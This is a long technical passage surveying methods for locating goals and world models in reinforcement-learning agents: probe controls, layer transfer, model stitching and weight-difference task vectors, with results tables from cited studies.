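A probe is trained, so part of its score may reflect its own learning. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. In their control tasks, each word type gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

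The last column of the corridor table is a control task of this kind. With one unit per cell, the selectivity for B's value is 1 − 1 = 0, which correctly indicates that the probe can fit anything. With position stored as a single number, it is 0.996 − 0.25 = 0.75, which looks like a real finding even though cell 5 is still not a goal for agent A. A better baseline is to fit the same kind of probe to the true state variables. If position alone predicts B's value just as well, the agent's activations add nothing. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly argues that the definition of what a probe is claimed to find should include such baselines, because a deterministic network's input already constrains all its later activations.

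An untrained network is another useful comparison. If a layer of 64 units with random weights receives the one-unit-per-cell code, its five activation patterns will almost certainly be linearly independent. A linear probe can then fit any five numbers exactly, so the untrained network would score 1 in every column.

Making the probe less flexible gives limited help. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that a more expressive probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, while a restricted one may miss information that is hard to extract. The corridor's five-weight probe is about as simple as a probe can be, yet it still finds a value that the agent never learned.

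Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shows how much such baselines matter in practice. The study probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two learned simulators that predict the next frames of Atari games, for the positions of objects on the screen. These are the best R² scores of linear probes on Breakout:

| Source of the activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
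| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

A negative R² means that the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The simulators clearly learned something about the ball. Their near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are almost no evidence of what training taught them, because a linear probe can read both straight from the pixels. The type of probe also mattered. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a small neural network scored 0.91. An experimenter using only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the layer no longer encoded the ball's position.

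### Whether every agent encodes the state

The first column of the predicted table requires all agents to encode the state. Allchin (2026) tested this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with hidden automata, simple machines that move between a few internal states as they read symbols. For the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent picks the symbol with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and gets a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Allchin computed the best achievable success rate, reported each agent's success as a fraction of it, and measured how much more accurate a linear probe for the state was than always guessing the most common state.

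The optimiser made a large difference to both the agents' scores and the probes' accuracy. On parity, A2C, a simple policy-gradient method, scored 0.66, no better than random play at 0.67, and its probe beat guessing by only 0.01. PPO scored 0.79, with a probe gap over guessing of 0.13. On a harder counting task (is the binary number divisible by 3?), A2C scored 0.51 with a gap of 0.02, and PPO scored 0.96 with a gap of 0.34. On each task the two agents had the same environment and reward, so an experimenter who compared A with B using a weak optimiser might find no shared state to match.

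One of Allchin's manipulations, potential-based shaping, changed the reward but not the best policy. It raised the probe gap on parity to 0.30, while the unshaped combinations of optimiser and credit scheme reached at most 0.20. Two agents can therefore differ in how well they encode the world even when their rewards have the same best policy.

Allchin then trained PPO agents on 153 new automata, using a recurrent network that could represent the state when trained on correct answers. Probes failed to recover the state in 106 cases, meaning that on average they closed less than half the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. Of these failures, 86 came from the 103 permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same successor, so the agent has to track the whole sequence. Agents reached 85% of the best possible success rate in only 2 of the 106 failing cases.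 Agents that do well therefore usually encode the state, and an experimenter should check that an agent performs well before interpreting a missing state variable.

The states chosen for probing also changed the results. When Allchin probed the same networks on random play instead of their own behaviour, ten automata went from passing to failing and four from failing to passing. If an agent keeps the machine in a few states, the machine's state can look easier to decode than it is.

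A perfect score for decoding the state doesn't show that a network has learned how the state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this in CartPole by planning with the true simulator and adding noise to its transitions. The current state could still be decoded with an R² of 1 while the reward fell. They recommend also predicting several steps ahead inside the network and comparing the result with the activations that the real observations produce. Two of the trained systems they tested, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high reward even when these predictions were very inaccurate. The state column of the table therefore tests only whether a network encodes where things are, which is a world model in the broad sense.

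### Equal probe scores, unequal agents

Probe scores can also fail to separate networks that perform very differently. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model that predicts future activations from images and actions, changing only the auxiliary training losses. A planner uses the model to push a block to a target position. It tries many action sequences and ranks them by how close their predicted activations are to the activations for a picture of the goal.

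| Version | Success | State R² | Action R² | Goal-directed action R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Extra loss for inferring the action | 64.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Four extra losses | 71.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Losses for the action and the goal-directed action | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The probe scores differ by at most 0.03, but success rates differ by 43 percentage points. Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap in success to the model's distance to the goal. For each of 30 start–goal pairs, they scored 64 random plans by both this distance and the real outcome. The average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.28 for the baseline and about 0.41 for the other versions.

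Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and one plan ends at (1, 0), closer than another that ends at (0, 2). If a network stores the first coordinate multiplied by 10, the first plan appears to be 10 away and the second still 2, so the planner picks the wrong one. A linear probe recovers both coordinates perfectly either way, because it can rescale them.

These results come from one training run per version and one pass through the data. With longer training, the baseline reaches 96%, against 98.7% for the best version. The results don't cover value probes, because the study's reward and value targets turned out to use the wrong coordinates. They do show that agents can have matching scores throughout the probe table and still act differently, because a later computation uses the information differently.

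### Editing the observation and watching the critic

Instead of fitting a probe, an experimenter can change the input and see how the agent's value estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this with a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gets 0.1 for gaining health and −0.1 for losing it.

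The agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states just before a successful diamond collection and made four versions of each, with the diamond and the pickaxe each present or absent. If the critic has learned this rule, it should give the highest value to the version with both. It did so 95.61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from ranking the versions at random.

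| Expected ordering | Share of cases in which it held |
|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe above the three other versions | 95.61% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe above the three other versions | 87.67% |
| Ripe plant above unripe plant | 99.31% |
| Late-game inventory lowers the value, in early and late scenes | 89.1% |
| Nearby water matters most when health and water are low | 82.25% |
| Nearby food matters most when health and food are low | 83.24% |

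This is good evidence that the critic combines facts about the game, but it doesn't distinguish a world model from a goal. The diamond test depends on both a rule of the game (diamonds require a pickaxe) and the reward (a first diamond earns a reward of 1). A critic trained with no reward for diamonds could represent the rule and still fail the test. The inventory result has a similar problem. Naderi and colleagues think the critic uses a full inventory as a sign that most achievements are complete, a shortcut for estimating the remaining reward.

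The evidence also comes from one agent trained with one seed. The edits weren't entirely neutral, since stone replaced the diamonds and the agent can mine stone. PPO's critic doesn't choose the actions, so its estimates don't establish what the actor responds to.

Naderi and colleagues also trained an agent in the same game with an extra penalty of 2 for dying. The original agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, and the penalty stopped this behaviour. The two agents differed in learning-rate schedule as well as reward. Naderi and colleagues compared how often each agent completed each achievement but did not report running the ordering tests on the second agent's critic. Those tests would show which orderings hold when the reward changes.

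### From decodable to used

Even if the table shows the predicted pattern after all the controls, the agent may not use what the probes found. In some clear cases, agents don't use it, or don't use it reliably.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes robot policies that receive a spoken-style instruction naming a target object. Linear probes identified the instructed target almost perfectly from the activations, yet the robots often failed to follow the instruction. Using a probe to look for a robot's goal would therefore have found the target it was told to reach, which wasn't always the one it pursued.

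Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found the same gap for the value of actions in three language models acting in a small grid with hidden obstacles and in a simulated web shop. In the grid, the model chose a worse move while the probe ranked the moves correctly in 34.2–58.3% of states, depending on the model. The model chose the better move while the probe ranked the moves wrongly in at most 1.8%. In the shop, the corresponding figures were 39.8–43.9% and 8.3–12.7%.

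Some of the evaluation probably took place inside the model. By the corridor argument, the probe may have calculated the values from an encoded map, and Luo and colleagues found that the map was decodable with very high accuracy. But a linear probe can't easily calculate a detour from a map, and theirs ranked moves correctly even where an obstacle blocked the direct route.

When they pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the models' choices changed only a little and inconsistently. Pushing along a direction fitted to how the activations change with the action values worked better. In the grid, for example, they fitted it by comparing matched observations in which a cell was blocked or free. The direction that best reads out a quantity can therefore be a poor one for changing it, so a failed push along a probe direction doesn't prove that the agent ignores the quantity.

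Interventions need their own controls, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. In Zhang's study of learned simulators, the size of shifts along the probe directions in IRIS correlated with the size of the changes in its predictions at 0.96 or above. But Zhang reports no comparison with shifts in random directions, so the result is weak evidence that IRIS uses the probe directions. Allchin made this comparison in seven policies trained with an additional loss for predicting the hidden state. Editing the activations along the decoded state direction produced the expected change of action in 32–68% of cases, against 0–21% for random directions of the same size. Allchin also tested agents trained on reward alone, on a task where the state was decodable but control was poor. Across five seeds, the edits worked in 4–47% of cases, against 4–7% for random directions,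 and in two of the seeds they did no better than random. Agents trained on the same reward can therefore differ in whether they act on a state that a probe can decode.

Another option is amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021), which deletes the directions that encode a property and measures the effect on behaviour, with the deletion of equally many random directions as a control. If agent A stores its position as a single number, deleting the direction that encodes B's value also deletes the position. In a maze, A would then get lost instead of heading competently for a different exit, so its behaviour would depend on that direction even though the direction doesn't represent a goal.

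A blank cell in the table isn't conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of language models that found 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where vectors taken from the model steered its output, although three kinds of decoder, including a small neural network, could not find the task's answer in the activations. So a layer where every probe scores at chance could still contain a goal that directs the agent.

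## Reusing one agent's layers in another

A probe shows that a quantity can be predicted from an agent's activations, but not that another agent could act on those activations. Two tests check this by building a new agent from parts of trained ones.

In a transfer test, the experimenter freezes agent A's early layers and trains new late layers, called a head, on reward B. The experimenter then compares the head's learning speed with that of an agent trained on reward B from scratch. If A's early layers hold a model of the environment that doesn't depend on A's goal, the new head should learn faster, wherever reward B is located.

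In a stitching test, the experimenter joins the early layers of trained agent A to the late layers of trained agent B. Li and colleagues did this with predictors trained without rewards. A small fitted layer usually translates between the two halves.

Both tests can fail because the agent's features lack the necessary information. For example, if an agent's features in the 3×3 grid encode only the column, no head trained on them could find the top row.

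### One maze with 173 possible goals

The closest published test changes only the goal in the environment. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze on a 15×15-pixel grid with 173 open cells. The agent sees an image showing its own position but not the goal's. It moves one cell at a time in four directions and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Each episode starts in a random cell and lasts at most 100 steps.

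Wang and colleagues first trained a DQN agent to reach one fixed goal. Its early layers turned the image into 32 numbers and passed them through an activation function. Its head, with two hidden layers of 64 units, turned the result into action values. Once the agent had finished 100 episodes in a row within the time limit, they froze the early layers and discarded the head. They then trained a new head for 100,000 steps on each of the 173 possible goals, including the original one.

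They produced 150 different sets of frozen features by varying three things:

- **The activation function.** ReLU, the usual choice, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The fuzzy tiling activation (FTA) sorts each of the 32 numbers into 20 bins and switches on only the units for nearby bins, so it produces 640 units that are mostly zero.
- **An additional training loss.** Some agents also had to reconstruct the image, for example, or predict their own coordinates or estimate the values of other goals.
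- **The random seed.** Each of the 30 designs had five runs.

The experiment tests 150 sets of features on 173 goals each, for a total of 25,950 combinations. All the features came from agents trained on the same goal, so the experiment tests how well features learned for one goal work for other goals. It doesn't compare features from agents trained on different goals.

Wang and colleagues ranked the goals by similarity to the original by computing the best policy for each goal and comparing the cells that these policies visit. On similar goals, many ReLU features did very well and beat the sparse FTA features. On dissimilar goals, many ReLU features were much worse than learning from scratch, and nearly as bad as a head trained directly on the raw image. Almost all the FTA features beat learning from scratch, and they worked about as well on dissimilar goals as on similar ones. Switching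 from ReLU to FTA made a bigger difference than adding any auxiliary loss.

FTA's larger number of units doesn't explain this result. Wang and colleagues also tested ReLU agents with 640 units, and those agents' features showed the same drop on dissimilar goals.

### What the maze implies for a shared world model

If the ReLU agent's early layers had been a reward-neutral model of the maze, the new goal's distance from the old one shouldn't have mattered. The drop suggests that the original goal had shaped the features. Wang and colleagues also gave each set of features a diversity score, which is high if states with similar values still get distinct activations and low if the features are specialised for one value function. Every set of FTA features scored higher than every set of ReLU features, which also suggests that the original goal had shaped the ReLU features. However, the FTA features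 that transferred best were among the least diverse FTA features.

This creates a problem for the comparison argument. Two ReLU agents with distant goals would probably have very different early layers, and the differences between the agents would include how each had specialised its representation of the maze. With FTA, the same two agents might differ less, although their goals would be just as far apart.

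A transfer test measures how quickly a head learns, not how much information the features contain. The raw image contains the agent's exact position, yet heads trained on it were not competitive. Poor transfer could therefore mean that the features lost the agent's position, or that they stored it in a form that was hard for the head to use.

Wang and colleagues also tried linear heads, which compute each action's value as a weighted sum of the features. With these heads, none of the pretrained features beat learning from scratch, with or without an additional loss. The maze agents didn't organise their knowledge as in the successor-feature formula Q = ψ · w, where a new goal needs only a new list of weights. The ReLU features failed partly because there were too few of them. With 32 features and a constant, a linear head has 33 adjustable numbers per action, too few to fit the values of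 all 173 cells for every possible goal. The FTA layer has 640 units, so its failure must come from how the features are arranged or how the head learns. Wang and colleagues suggest that reusable features may emerge in earlier layers and need to be combined nonlinearly.

*Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) proposes training a modified DQN to produce features φ(s) that should let a linear learner handle other tasks. For each new task, the learner only has to learn the weights w(a) in Q(s, a) = φ(s) · w(a).

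Training on several rewards should also make features more general. To test transfer with successor features, Tse and colleagues learned the features under the best policies for 1, 2, 4 or 8 randomly chosen rewards, because transfer improves as these rewards cover the possible rewards better. In the maze, the additional loss that helped ReLU features most trained the network to estimate the values of five other goals, in the four corners and the centre. But the same loss made the FTA features worse, so adding goals doesn't always make features more general.

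Wang and colleagues repeated the transfer test on Atari with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. They trained it on the default mode of Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout, froze its convolutional layers and trained new heads on other modes of the same game. The frozen layers generally beat learning from scratch, while frozen random layers mostly prevented learning. But the modes change the speed and appearance of objects, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of changing the reward. The learning algorithm also matters, since Halvagal and colleagues found that earlier training on another Atari game tended to help DQN but not PPO.

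### Exchanging encoders and controllers

Stitching doesn't depend on how fast a head learns, because both halves are already trained. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) split PPO agents into an encoder (the convolutional layers) and a controller (everything after them). The agents drove a car round a randomly generated track in CarRacing, a simulated environment seen from above.

Encoders trained separately store the same scene in different coordinates, so a controller can't normally use another agent's encoder. R3L solves this by describing each scene by its similarity to a fixed set of reference scenes, called anchors. Suppose one encoder represents a scene as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.8. If a second encoder rotates everything by 90 degrees and doubles it, the scene becomes (−8, 6) and the anchors become (0,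 2) and (−2, 0), but the similarities are still 0.6 and 0.8. A controller trained on similarities can therefore work with either encoder. Both encoders need matching anchor scenes, so the experimenters either recoloured images or replayed the same actions in both versions of the environment.

*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes a second method, SAPS, which works on ordinary agents without changing how they train. SAPS records both encoders' activations on paired scenes and fits an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from one encoder's activations to the other's. The controller receives the output of this alignment map.

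Most of the differences between the agents had nothing to do with reward:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Red or blue | Colour of the grass, normally green |
| Far | Camera zoomed out |
| Scrambled | Order of the action outputs |
| No idle | The "do nothing" action removed |
| Slow | No penalty per step, but a penalty of 100 for exceeding a speed of 35; episodes up to 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 |

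The main text of *R3L* describes the slow version as a change in the car's dynamics, but the appendix lists only a new reward and longer episodes. The slow version is therefore the only one that tests a change of reward.

The next table gives the average scores of controllers trained on green grass and stitched to encoders from agents trained on the four views (green, red, blue and far). The ranges cover the four encoders. "Whole agent" is an ordinary agent trained end to end on that version, and the "unaligned" column gives the scores when the halves are joined without alignment.

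| Controller's version | Whole agent | Unaligned | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 829 | 137 to 175 | 527 to 810 | 714 to 859 |
| Scrambled | 879 | 106 to 351 | 594 to 804 | 738 to 846 |
| No idle | 889 | 144 to 349 | 673 to 828 | 626 to 853 |
| Slow | 996 | −49 to 148 | 268 to 564 | 746 to 824 |

The most useful comparison joins the green encoder from the standard task to the slow controller, because both agents saw the same picture and drove the same car. With SAPS, this combination scored 764, 23% below the whole agent's 996. Joining the encoder and controller of two standard green agents trained with different seeds lowered the score by only about 1%, from 829 to 822. With R3L, the slow-controller combination scored 57% below an R3L agent trained end to end on the slow task, which scored only 624, and the change of seed lowered the score by 6%.

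Most of the standard encoder's features are therefore usable under the new reward, but the loss is larger than the seed baseline. One possible reason is that the standard encoder represents speed less precisely, since its own reward set no speed limit. Another is that mistakes are penalized more heavily in the slow task, where one burst of speed loses 100 points. The SAPS scores for this pairing had a standard deviation of 287, so some combinations did much worse than the average.

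### Where the exchange failed

SAPS did badly in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. The experimenters varied the background colour and the strength of gravity, but not the reward. At the normal gravity of −10, whole agents scored 221 on a white background and 192 on red. Stitched agents scored between 8 and 52. When the controller came from an agent trained at a gravity of −3, the scores were −242 and −204.

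The failure occurs even when both agents trained on the same task. Stitching a white encoder to a white controller from another seed gave an average score of only 19. The R3L agents had similar trouble in Atari games, where only the background colour varied. In Pong, whole R3L agents scored 20 or 21 out of a possible 21, while stitched ones averaged between −7 and 8, even when both halves had trained on the same background.

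Similarity scores did not predict the failure in LunarLander. After alignment, the activations for matching scenes had a high cosine similarity, as in CarRacing. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that landing is sensitive to small errors in the activations, whereas a driver can correct a mistake on the next turn. Insulla and colleagues prove that kernel alignment limits the error that stitching can add to individual predictions. This doesn't rule out failure, because an agent's error at one step changes the states it meets afterwards, so small errors can add up to a crash.

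In LunarLander, stitched agents fail even when they were trained on the same goal with different seeds. Without this seed baseline, an experimenter who stitched agents with different goals might attribute the failure to the goals.

### A goal module or a policy module

A controller that still respects the speed limit after moving to a new encoder may contain the goal, but it also contains nearly everything else the agent needs to choose actions, such as how to take a corner and which output means "brake". Ricciardi and colleagues describe the split between encoder and controller as one between features specific to the observations and "task-specific decision rules", which are a policy.

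Replacing the controller redirects the agent but also replaces its competence, so the controller doesn't count as a goal representation. Swapping the whole agent would change the behaviour too. The scrambled version shows this because its controller brings a different output order but the same goal.

The slow version is also a mild change of goal. Both agents must get round the track, one of them below a certain speed. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses a velocity limit as an example of a task an agent should be able to achieve with exploration patterns it has already learned. Unlike the maze experiment, these experiments did not move the destination. Ricciardi and colleagues expect an affine map may not be enough for tasks with drastically different rewards.

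The reward weights w in successor features are one example of a smaller module. *Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes refitting only these weights when the reward changes. The weights contain no driving skill, but values computed with the refitted weights still describe the old policy.

An experimenter could look for a smaller part of an agent that carries its goal by stitching at later and later layers. Suppose agents A and B seek different exits from a maze. If an agent made from A's early layers and B's late layers heads for B's exit, the experimenter can move the cut one layer later, so that less of B remains. The last cut at which the combined agent still walks competently to B's exit gives the smallest part of B that carries the goal. That part may still be most of a policy, but it narrows the search.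 The experimenter would also need to repeat the series with two agents trained on the same reward, to see how much each cut reduces competence by itself.

### How a stitching layer can supply the answer

This procedure works only if the fitted layer between the two halves does no more than translate. Many stitching studies instead train the layer on the task itself, with both halves frozen, and count the halves as similar if the combined network performs well. This method, called task loss matching, trains the layer to do whatever improves performance, even if that goes beyond translation.

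A stitching layer can introduce a goal that neither agent had. In the corridor, a stitching layer could connect the early layers of agent A, which have one unit per cell, to the late layers of an agent C whose reward is in cell 3. C's late layers take a single number, the position, and move the agent right if it is below 3 and left if it is above 3. If the stitching layer is trained on a reward for cell 5, it can output 1 whatever A's activations are. C's late layers then move the agent right in every cell, as they would in cell 1, so the combined agent reaches cell 5 and stays there.

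Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found related failures in image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, varying only the seed within each architecture. They then repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between networks and added an easier test within each network, in which every layer should be most similar to itself.

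| Method | Finds the same layer within a network (ResNet / transformer) | Finds the corresponding layer in another network (ResNet / transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
| Direct matching, by performance | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% / 100% | 93% / 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |

Under task loss matching, a layer should be closest to itself, but in the transformers some other layer came out closer in about three cases out of four. Training the stitching layers caused this, because they started from a solution that passed this test.

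Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to separate its normal activations from unusual ones, in order to find out what the trained stitching layers were doing. In most cases, the detector completely separated the stitched activations from the receiving network's own, even though the combined network classified images very well. The stitching layer was producing inputs that had not occurred in the receiving half's training but still led to the right answers.

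A failed stitch is more trustworthy than a successful one. If even a layer trained for performance can't make two halves work together, Balogh and Jelasity accept the failure as evidence that the representations aren't functionally similar.

### Two proposed repairs

The first repair is direct matching. The experimenter passes the same inputs through both networks and fits the layer to reproduce the receiving network's activations, without training on the task. In the corridor, the layer would have to turn A's five units into the form of position that C's late layers take as input. The combined agent would then go to cell 3, correctly showing that C's goal lies in its late layers. SAPS fits its map this way, so the objection that the stitching layer learned the task does not apply to its CarRacing results.

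Balogh and Jelasity also used a test by Ding and colleagues that removes principal components from a layer. A good measure should give a larger difference when the removal lowers a probe's accuracy more. Across three image datasets and both architectures, the rank correlation between the measured difference and the drop in accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching and 0.63 to 0.90 for linear CKA.

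Direct matching can also mislead when features always occur together. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that networks relying on different visual cues can still be stitched together successfully. Building on this result, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on ordinary images and another on images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The second network did barely better than chance without the pixel. Yet its deep layers could be stitched to the first network with high agreement, both by direct matching and by methods that train on the output.

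Their repair, invariance-aware stitching, tests whether the two networks ignore the same things:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations at the stitching point nearly match those for the image.
2. Fit the stitching layer on these artificial images, using the second network's own response to them as the target.
3. Test the combined network on ordinary images.

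If the first network relies only on the coloured pixel, its artificial images need to preserve only that pixel. The second network relies on the object, so its responses to these images will have little to do with the original class, and the fitted layer will be wrong for ordinary images. In the experiment, agreement between the two networks quickly fell to chance as the stitching point moved deeper, while agreement between networks that differed only by seed fell much less.

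Athanasiadis and colleagues also added the pixel when fitting the stitching layer between two networks trained without it. Standard stitching layers learned to exploit the pixel, much as the layer in the corridor introduced a new goal. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced this effect, often to almost nothing.

The same method could catch a difference in goals that direct matching misses. Suppose one agent goes to the red cell and another to the left-hand wall, and the red cell was next to the wall throughout training. The first agent's early layers might represent only the colour, while the second agent's late layers respond to the wall. Because "red" and "at the wall" always coincide in the training states, direct matching can map one to the other perfectly, and the stitched agent behaves normally. The first agent's early layers represent a red cell in the middle of the corridor the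 same way as cell 1, but the second agent responds to the two differently, so fitting the layer on such states would expose the mismatch.

All of this evidence on repairs comes from image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the repairs against. Agents also pose a problem that classifiers don't, because an image grown from random noise may look like nothing in the environment, and an agent's response to it may reveal little about where the agent would go. In a simulator, the experimenter can instead build valid states by moving the red cell or the wall, but must first suspect that the red cell matters.

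## Retraining one agent on a second reward

Separately trained agents store what they know in different coordinates, so comparing them takes an alignment map or a stitching layer, and either can create or hide differences. An experimenter can avoid both by training only one agent from scratch:

1. Train an agent on reward A and save its weights, θ_A.
2. Continue training the same agent on reward B in the same environment, and save its new weights, θ_B.
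3. Study the difference, τ = θ_B − θ_A.

If the agent learned a good world model under reward A, it has little left to learn about the environment in the second stage, so τ should mostly reflect the change of goal. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) calls τ a "task vector", and its agents are copies of one language model that reinforcement learning has specialised for different tasks. An experimenter can subtract activations instead of weights, which is more common in work on language models.

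### Shared coordinates

Each unit in the retrained agent started as the unit in the same position in the original agent, so the experimenter can subtract their activations without centring or rotating them first. This keeps differences that centring would remove, such as the constant gap of 10 between the distance units of the carts with targets at 5 and −5.

The weights can be just as clear. With a target g, the compact cart controller that never stores an estimate becomes

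new push = (1 − L)(1 − K) × last push − KL × (new reading − g).

When Q = R = 1, the best controller's next push is 0.146 × last push − 0.382 × new reading + 1.91 for a target of 5. For a target of −5, only the last term changes, to −1.91. If retraining reached the best controller, the weight change τ would be zero everywhere except in the constant that sets the target. Larger networks can produce the same behaviour with many different weights, so retraining may also change weights unrelated to the goal.

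Averaging the weights of two networks is a rough test of whether they share coordinates. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second weight. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both copy the input to the output, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs 0. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes separate agents for web browsing, general use of graphical interfaces and small games, all trained from one trained checkpoint. Averaging the agents' weights preserved the skills of each. *LEMUR* (2026) reports an experiment in which averaging failed. Two policies for a simulated cheetah were trained from the same random weights, with rewards that weighted two objectives 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6. The averaged policies performed poorly under both rewards, although the rewards were similar.

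The two experiments also differ in model size and algorithm, but they suggest that the agents need to start from the same trained weights, and that sharing random initial weights isn't enough. The learning rate matters too. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which introduced adding and subtracting weight differences, reports that differences between image models combined best when fine-tuning used low learning rates.

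Comparing agents with a common start still requires a seed baseline. *MultiSTEVE-1s* is a collection of Minecraft agents that follow instructions. Some of their training runs differed only in the least significant bit of one initial weight, yet these agents acted nearly as differently from each other as agents with entirely different random weights and data order. Several attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier frames to use) kept their roles through fine-tuning, but how strongly they attended to the same frame varied substantially between agents. An experimenter therefore needs several retraining runs on reward B, and several more that continue on reward A, to see how much of τ comes from extra training.

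Agents also quickly lose abilities from their earlier training during ordinary fine-tuning, according to *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. Methods that preserve those abilities doubled the best result for neural networks in the game NetHack. The usual explanation, given in *Same State, Different Task* (2021), is that learning a new task overwrites parameters that the old one needed. In the five-cell corridor, an agent retrained to stay in cell 5 rarely visits cell 1, so training no longer maintains what it knew about cell 1. The loss of that knowledge also becomes part of τ.

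### An attempt to isolate the objective

One researcher tried this procedure on a small agent to find out where it stored its objective. The researcher trained the agent on reward A for a long time, so that further training would hardly change its knowledge of the environment, and then on reward B until it performed reasonably well. Ideally the two rewards would have had nothing in common, but the researcher later admitted to not taking enough care to ensure this. The write-up contains no numbers, so we can't tell how large any effect was.

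The change in weights, τ, did not isolate the objective. The researcher attributed this to wrongly assuming that the network works out its policy at run time from a stored objective and what it has learned about the environment. Suppose a corridor agent stores a target cell g and always moves towards it. Retraining it to go to cell 5 rather than cell 1 only has to change g. If the agent instead stores a preferred action for each of the five cells, retraining has to reverse all five actions, and τ then contains a whole policy for reward B.

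The researcher next subtracted the update from the original agent, which gives the weights

θ_A − τ = 2θ_A − θ_B.

If τ pointed towards pursuing reward B, subtracting it might produce an agent that tried to minimise reward B. The subtraction would also damage the agent's other abilities, so the researcher first trained the new agent briefly on reward A to repair them. The repaired agent showed no visible tendency to avoid reward B. The researcher later concluded that the method had assumed a linear relation between weights and rewards, in which reversing a change to the weights reverses the goal.

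That assumption holds for some ways of storing a goal. With successor features, retraining from cell 1 to cell 5 changes the reward weights w from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting that update from the original weights gives (2, 0, 0, 0, −1). If its predictions are accurate, the agent would then seek cell 1 and avoid cell 5. The assumption fails for the cart. Retraining it from a target of 5 to −5 lowers its constant by 3.82, and subtracting that update from the original constant raises it to 5.73, which sets the target to 15. An agent that minimised the second reward would drive away from −5 without limit, but the cart would settle at 15.

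Rewards do combine linearly in one well-understood case, though in the outputs and not in the weights. If training maximises reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally between two answers, β is 1, and the first answer earns a reward of 1. The trained policy picks that answer 73% of the time. If the reward is −1 instead, the trained policy picks it 27% of the time. The odds exactly reverse, but nothing guarantees that the weights will too. *PoEM* (2026) works in this setting, and combines policies trained on several rewards to predict the policy for a new reward without training that policy.

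*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes later methods for language models that train models on two opposite objectives and subtract one model's weights from the other's, instead of negating a single update. For an agent, that would mean retraining one copy on reward B and another on −B. If the first update is d + c and the second is −d + c, where c is the change common to both, their difference is 2d. Negating the first update alone gives −d − c, which reverses c as well. But the two updates may not have this form, because an agent that seeks a cell and one that avoids it visit different states.

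The researcher also proposed, but didn't test, canceling unwanted changes by retraining many copies of the agent on different unrelated rewards and averaging the updates. This would cancel unwanted changes that vary from run to run, but also much of the change specific to each new goal. Suppose every update is c + dᵢ, where c is shared by all updates and dᵢ is specific to one reward, and all these parts are equal in size and orthogonal to each other. (*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* reports that weight differences from different tasks are typically close to orthogonal in image models.) After averaging 100 updates, c keeps its full size, while the reward-specific parts together shrink to a tenth of it. The average would then mostly contain changes common to every retraining run. These could include dropping goal A, which would be useful to find, but also general forgetting.

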